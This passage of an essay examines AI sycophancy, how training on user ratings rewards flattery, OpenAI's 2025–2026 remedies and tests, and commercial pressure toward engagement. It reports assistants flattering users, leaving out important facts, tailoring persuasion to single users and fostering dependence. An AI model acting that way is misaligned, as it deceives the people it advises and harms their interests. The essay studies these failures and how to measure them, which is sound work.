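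The criticism has much less force when the user is missing a fact. The job applicant didn't know that the letter left out his driving licence. His preference between letters with and without it wasn't unstable, so we can say, without a theory about his inner self, that his praise didn't serve his interests.

Sugden's argument doesn't justify training on ratings either. He defends people's opportunity to choose for themselves, but a thumbs-up affects what everyone else gets. If enough people approve of flattery, users who prefer candour can no longer choose it. His reasoning better supports letting users choose between settings or switch easily between rival assistants. When Ibrahim and colleagues offered people three styles, a majority chose the sycophantic one. Sugden could accept users making the same choice, provided they knew what they were choosing.

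### When the assistant shapes the person who rates it

Hayek's reply applies to much of what assistants do. People liked being agreed with long before AI existed, and those who picked the sycophantic AI out of three had exchanged only a few messages with it. It satisfied a desire they largely already had, though some may have acquired that desire from other assistants.

An assistant still differs from Hayek's competing advertisers. Everyone who sees an advertisement for silk shirts sees the same one, and the next page may advertise wool. An assistant can tailor its persuasion to a single user, as one learned to do in simulations by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, and no competitor takes part in the conversation. The assistant may also be the user's main source of the facts needed to judge its advice.

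Competition still exists, because people can ask another assistant or a friend, but an assistant may make them less inclined to. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had a single conversation with the sycophantic AI felt more strongly than users of the neutral AI that they had talked the problem through enough. They also expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand. Both effects were small, and in the three-week trial people didn't spend less time with others. The evidence therefore suggests that Hayek's safeguard could weaken among people who rely on one assistant for personal advice, but it doesn't show that assistants stop users from seeking other opinions.

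Even where the safeguard holds, his reply answers only the question of whether a learned want deserves respect. A developer also needs to know whether ratings are rising because the assistant has improved or because it has taught its users to like what it does.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by combining two existing ones. Researchers would randomly assign people a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks or longer, then let everyone choose among all three without labels. If about the same share of each group chose the sycophantic AI, the preference would mostly be the users' own, and Hayek's reply would apply almost fully. If people who had used the sycophantic AI chose it much more often, the assistant would have produced part of the approval its developer counted in its favour. Researchers could then show everyone their earlier conversations, with the omitted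 facts added, to find out whether they still approved of the advice as well as the style.

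## Attempts to correct the signals, and commercial pressure against them

After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised in two posts to change how it trains and approves models. In the first, it said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let more people test models before release. In the second, it promised tests for sycophancy and a rule that bad behaviour could stop a launch even if users liked the model in an A/B test.

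### Limiting the weight of users' approval

A developer can give ratings less weight in training. OpenAI says it did this after April 2025 so that user feedback wouldn't have too much influence on later models, according to the Wall Street Journal article that Low reproduced. The company appears not to have published the weights.

The right limit depends on how well the other reward signals detect the fault. In the job-letter example, the frank reply was ahead of the flattering one by 0.4 on correctness and behind by 0.5 on liking. If the two weights add up to 1, the frank reply wins as long as the weight on liking stays below this limit:

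limit = correctness gap ÷ (correctness gap + liking gap) = 0.4 ÷ 0.9 = 0.44

Now suppose the correctness signal barely reflects the missing driving licence, so the correctness gap shrinks to 0.1 and the limit falls to 0.17. A weight of 0.3, which was safe in the first case, would now reward flattery. The developer could choose a very low weight for every conversation, but would then lose much of the useful feedback users can give, such as that an explanation was confusing.

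OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company scored responses for sycophancy, using conversations typical of real use, and made the score a reward signal in GPT-5's training. This lets a developer counter flattery without discarding the information in users' ratings. But the model may learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scoring detects, or to withhold deserved praise.

OpenAI continued to learn from users' choices. GPT-5 sends each request to one of several models, and OpenAI trains the program that picks the model partly on which responses users prefer and when they switch models themselves.

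Ratings may not be the only source of flattery, so a developer that ignored them might not eliminate it. Enrique Cortés-Rello, an AI specialist quoted in Expansión's *¿La IA te dice lo que quieres oír?* (2026), sees no evidence that companies designed their models to keep people hooked. He thinks the models learned to flatter from human writing, because people like to please one another.

### Testing for sycophancy before release

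One simple test for sycophancy is to give an assistant opposite opinions in separate conversations. The reporter in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it agreed with "part of that". In a new conversation, the reporter said that social media had made people lonelier, and ChatGPT answered "Broadly, yes". It may have been agreeing with whatever the user said, or the second claim may have better evidence. A serious test needs many such pairs and an independent judgement of which claims are true.

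OpenAI tests for sycophancy with a fixed set of prompts that tend to draw it out. It also measured sycophancy in GPT-5's main model, which answers most questions, in early A/B tests with real users.

| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed prompts | Sycophancy in real use, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version of GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, main model | 0.052 | −69% (free users), −75% (paying users) |
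| GPT-5, slower reasoning model | 0.040 | – |

The results from real use come from a random sample of responses, so the improvement isn't confined to the test prompts. But they don't show how common sycophancy is, because a 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of responses to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. OpenAI also took all the measurements itself, after training GPT-5 on a sycophancy score. If it used similar scoring for training and testing, the test wouldn't detect any sycophancy that the training score had overlooked.

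A test can also detect extravagant praise but miss an omission. The grader could not mark down the reply about the application letter without knowing that the advertisement asked for a driving licence.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) acknowledges that reducing sycophancy sometimes makes users less satisfied. It says GPT-5 brought other measurable gains but gives no satisfaction figures, so outsiders can't tell whether reducing sycophancy in GPT-5 lowered user satisfaction, or by how much.

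When users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI made it use phrases like "good question" and "great start" more often. OpenAI's internal tests found no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, but that result depends on what the company counts as flattery. Praising a question is useful if most questions don't get the same praise. A test that looks for agreement with false claims could pass an assistant that praises every question.

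OpenAI has since put more effort into testing how its models treat vulnerable people. In October 2025, it reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. By May 2026, it was testing models with simulated users who tried to draw out bad responses over long conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Instant did about as well as its predecessor. It scored lower on emotional reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant, and OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in experiments with real users.

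Zvi objects in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's mental health tests for GPT-5.5 check only whether the model broke a policy. An assistant could pass them and still praise every business plan it reads.

Outside researchers have also found improvements. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* mentions a study involving City University of New York and King's College London, in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. The nonprofit lab Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These findings are stronger evidence than a company's tests of its own product, though they concern dangerous conversations rather than everyday flattery. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* argues that little is clear about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users, apart from a few company reports.

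### Letting experts and volunteers object

Under the rule OpenAI announced in May 2025, experts' doubts can stop a launch even if nobody can quantify them. The main evidence for this rule is that OpenAI's testers sensed something wrong with the April update and were right. One success is little evidence of how often such experts raise false alarms. Blocking an update also prevents anyone from checking the experts' judgment against the public's response.

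In the earlier invented example of candidate updates, blocking every update the experts disliked would reduce the flattering share of released updates from 27% to about 12%, but it would also delay or discard one in five sound updates.

Managers may be reluctant to accept that downside. Schechner and colleagues report that in December 2025 OpenAI's executives overruled employees who wanted to postpone GPT-5.2 to improve it. There is no sign that these employees were worried about flattery, but managers can dismiss a warning about flattery just as easily unless binding rules prevent them.

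OpenAI has shown that it can set binding rules about behaviour. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within the limits set for it, before staff could use it widely. OpenAI required this because Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws without guidance. A company may well be less strict about a model's flattery than about its ability to break into computers.

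The second post also proposed an early "alpha" phase for some launches, in which volunteers would try a model and give direct feedback. Like the people who complained about the April update, volunteers can explain what they dislike, but they would do so before the model reaches everyone. However, they are likely to be enthusiasts who are alert to changes in a model, and may not resemble someone asking for advice after a divorce.

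A small group can easily miss a rare problem. If an update harms one user in 1,000, a group of 500 typical users has a 39% chance of including anyone it harms. With 5,000 users the chance is over 99%, though those harmed may not complain.

### Asking people later

In its first post, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but it appears not to have explained how it measures this. It could ask users some time after a conversation whether the answer was useful. Results from such surveys don't seem to be public for assistants, so the nearest evidence comes from social media, where companies have tried to replace clicks with surveys.

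*Retentive Relevance*, a Meta study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, tested three survey questions on a large social media platform. They asked people how likely they were to return for more posts like the video they had just seen, whether it matched their interests, and whether it had been worth their time. The researchers showed the questions after randomly chosen videos, including ones people had skipped, and adjusted the results for differences between those who answered and those who didn't. An assistant's developer could use the same method to hear from people who never click thumbs-up.

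Answers to the question about returning predicted next-day return better than answers to the other two questions, clicks or likes did. The team then trained a model to predict answers for posts nobody had been asked about and used its predictions to rank posts. In a 14-day A/B test, this raised engagement, retention and the quality of the content people saw.

For a developer who wants to know what people want on reflection, these results have two drawbacks. People answered immediately after the video, so they were predicting their behaviour before they could see any consequences. The researchers also judged the questions by how well they predicted return visits, and "Was this video worth your time?" did worse on that measure, although it is closer to asking whether the video did the person any good. Answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.63, so ranking posts by one will often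 give a different order from ranking them by the other.

Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), which is also about recommendation systems, considers the settings people choose the best evidence of their long-term preferences. But only a fraction of users change their settings, and surveys usually reach few people. The institute suggests extrapolating from those who do answer, and checking the result against outside surveys that ask people whether they regret their time on a platform. Outside surveys have an advantage because the company doesn't choose the questions.

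For an assistant, a survey a week later would give the job applicant time to hear from the employer. The developer would also have to keep a record linking him to the conversation and interrupt him with a question about something he may have forgotten.

### Training on hindsight

A developer could also attach each of these later verdicts to the original response and train a reward model to predict what users say afterwards instead of what they click at the time. Some people have returned to Claude to say they regretted sending a message, which suggests that such verdicts exist, although they are rare.

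They would also be a biased sample. Suppose 1,000 applicants send letters that leave out something important. Perhaps 300 discover the omission, and 30 of them complain. If the developer treats silence as satisfaction, it trains the reward model as if the advice had worked 97% of the time. If the developer uses only explicit verdicts, it has few examples, and none from the 700 applicants who never discovered the omission.

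Simulated consequences would be faster to collect and more plentiful than real ones. A language model could write what probably happens after the applicant sends his letter, and a person could judge the assistant's advice after reading that outcome. The advice would get a bad score if the simulated employer rejected the applicant for the missing licence. But the score would depend on the simulation, so training would again reward the flattering reply if the model wrote that the employer overlooked the licence.

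### Keeping a comparison group

A developer can test whether a change is good for people over several months by keeping a randomly chosen group on the old version and comparing it with everyone else. Google's advertising experiments showed that long comparisons can reveal slow changes in habits. In an assistant, they could also reveal a warm tone losing its appeal.

Long comparisons are difficult because assistants change so often. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it a year earlier, or about one every ten weeks. A six-month comparison would cover two or three such updates. The developer would learn whether they had helped overall, but would need further tests to find out which ones had. Meanwhile, the comparison group would miss improvements or keep using a model the company already considered too flattering.

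Developers who run longer tests still have to choose what to measure. If they compare only return visits, an assistant that makes people dependent may still score higher after six months.

### Two code oranges and a code red

All these remedies take time, and some may lower the metrics a company uses to judge its product. OpenAI declared a "code orange", an internal call for urgent action, twice in 2025. The first, in the spring, brought more resources to work on sycophancy, and the second, in October, was about growth.

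In the October message, which came with the goal of 5% more daily users, Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley said the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Two months earlier, OpenAI had presented GPT-5's lower sycophancy as an achievement.

In December, Altman declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models in the arena ranking. He told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. His first priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals", and he gave a top place in the arena as an example of what he wanted. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of relying on these signals. The signals were attractive because GPT-4o had produced what one person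 who worked on it called a "'wow' bump" in daily use. Some employees had warned that overusing them could make a model unsafe.

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI also delayed its advertising plans to work on the product. This postponed potential income, so the memo wasn't simply a demand for revenue.

A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, which allows it to make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. This is compatible with the memo, because a developer can use more feedback and also strengthen its checks. But the pressure to follow user feedback is stronger, because managers have a target for daily users and can see the number on a dashboard. If the company loses 1% of those users by acting on the experts' objections, it will know within a week, while the harm the experts prevented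 may never appear in any figure.

OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement", and the Astra system card adds that the model should not encourage exclusive relationships or dependence in users of any age. But a count of daily users includes both someone who has become dependent on the assistant and someone who wanted a recipe. Meta's researchers say more directly in published papers that they want people to return. Bakhshi and colleagues treat higher retention and engagement as successes, and the team behind Meta's social characters also used engagement to judge new versions. Neither approach necessarily leads to flattery, but with either one, a developer needs another measure to detect it.

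Commercial pressure doesn't always keep a model in service. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, even though it had helped drive ChatGPT's growth. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model* reports that officials said in internal meetings that they had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. By then, few people still used it, and OpenAI faced 13 lawsuits from users or their families. The plaintiffs' lawyers claim some of the credit for the retirement. Concern for users, fear of liability and low usage were all reasons to retire the model, so the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a harmful model that was still bringing in users.

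### Who decides which approval counts

After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". The need to interpret feedback weakens the comparison between user signals and prices. Hayek's manufacturer can respond to a higher price of tin without asking why it rose, but an AI developer that corrects its signals has to ask why people approved. The developer also has to decide how much weight to give to whether users like a response, whether "good question" counts as flattery, which experts can stop a launch, and whether to believe what a user says today or next month.

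These people need to know what millions of strangers would want on reflection, in situations that mostly don't appear in logs. That is close to the knowledge Hayek thought no planning board could have. OpenAI has said it is exploring ways to use broader, democratic feedback to shape ChatGPT's default behaviour, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests that small groups of users deliberate on what a platform should aim for. Either could give the company knowledge it lacks, but someone would still have to choose the questions and decide how to use the answers in training.

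A defender of markets can reply that firms have always had to interpret demand. If a kettle sells badly, the sales figures don't show whether customers dislike the handle, the colour or the noise, so the manufacturer's managers have to guess centrally. Prices spare the buyer of tin from investigating the mines, but they have never been enough to work out how to design a kettle. The manufacturer has a reason to guess well because rivals can guess differently and customers can buy from them. In the same way, a developer that misjudges how much candour people want may lose them to a competitor that judges better. Nobody needs to know the right answer in advance, which is what Hayek meant by competition as a discovery procedure.

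This reply is right that interpretation alone doesn't distinguish AI developers from other firms, but it depends on customers being able to tell which firm guessed better. They can tell when a kettle leaks or a program crashes. But the applicant who tries two assistants may notice only that one was more encouraging about his letter, especially if the other included its warning about the licence in a long list of criticisms.

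In the October code orange, competition tested OpenAI's judgement that a less agreeable model would serve people better. By Turley's account, users didn't like the model. They may have disliked a coldness unrelated to its candour, or they may have missed being flattered. Lower use would not distinguish between these explanations. If rival developers also train for the arena, they may all misread what people want in the same way, leaving users with no better assistant to switch to.

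Outside tests could make this competition more useful. Users can't see what an assistant has left out of its answers, but they could read in a published comparison that one assistant misses important faults twice as often as another. Developers would then have a commercial reason to make their assistants candid, even if customers didn't notice the omissions themselves.
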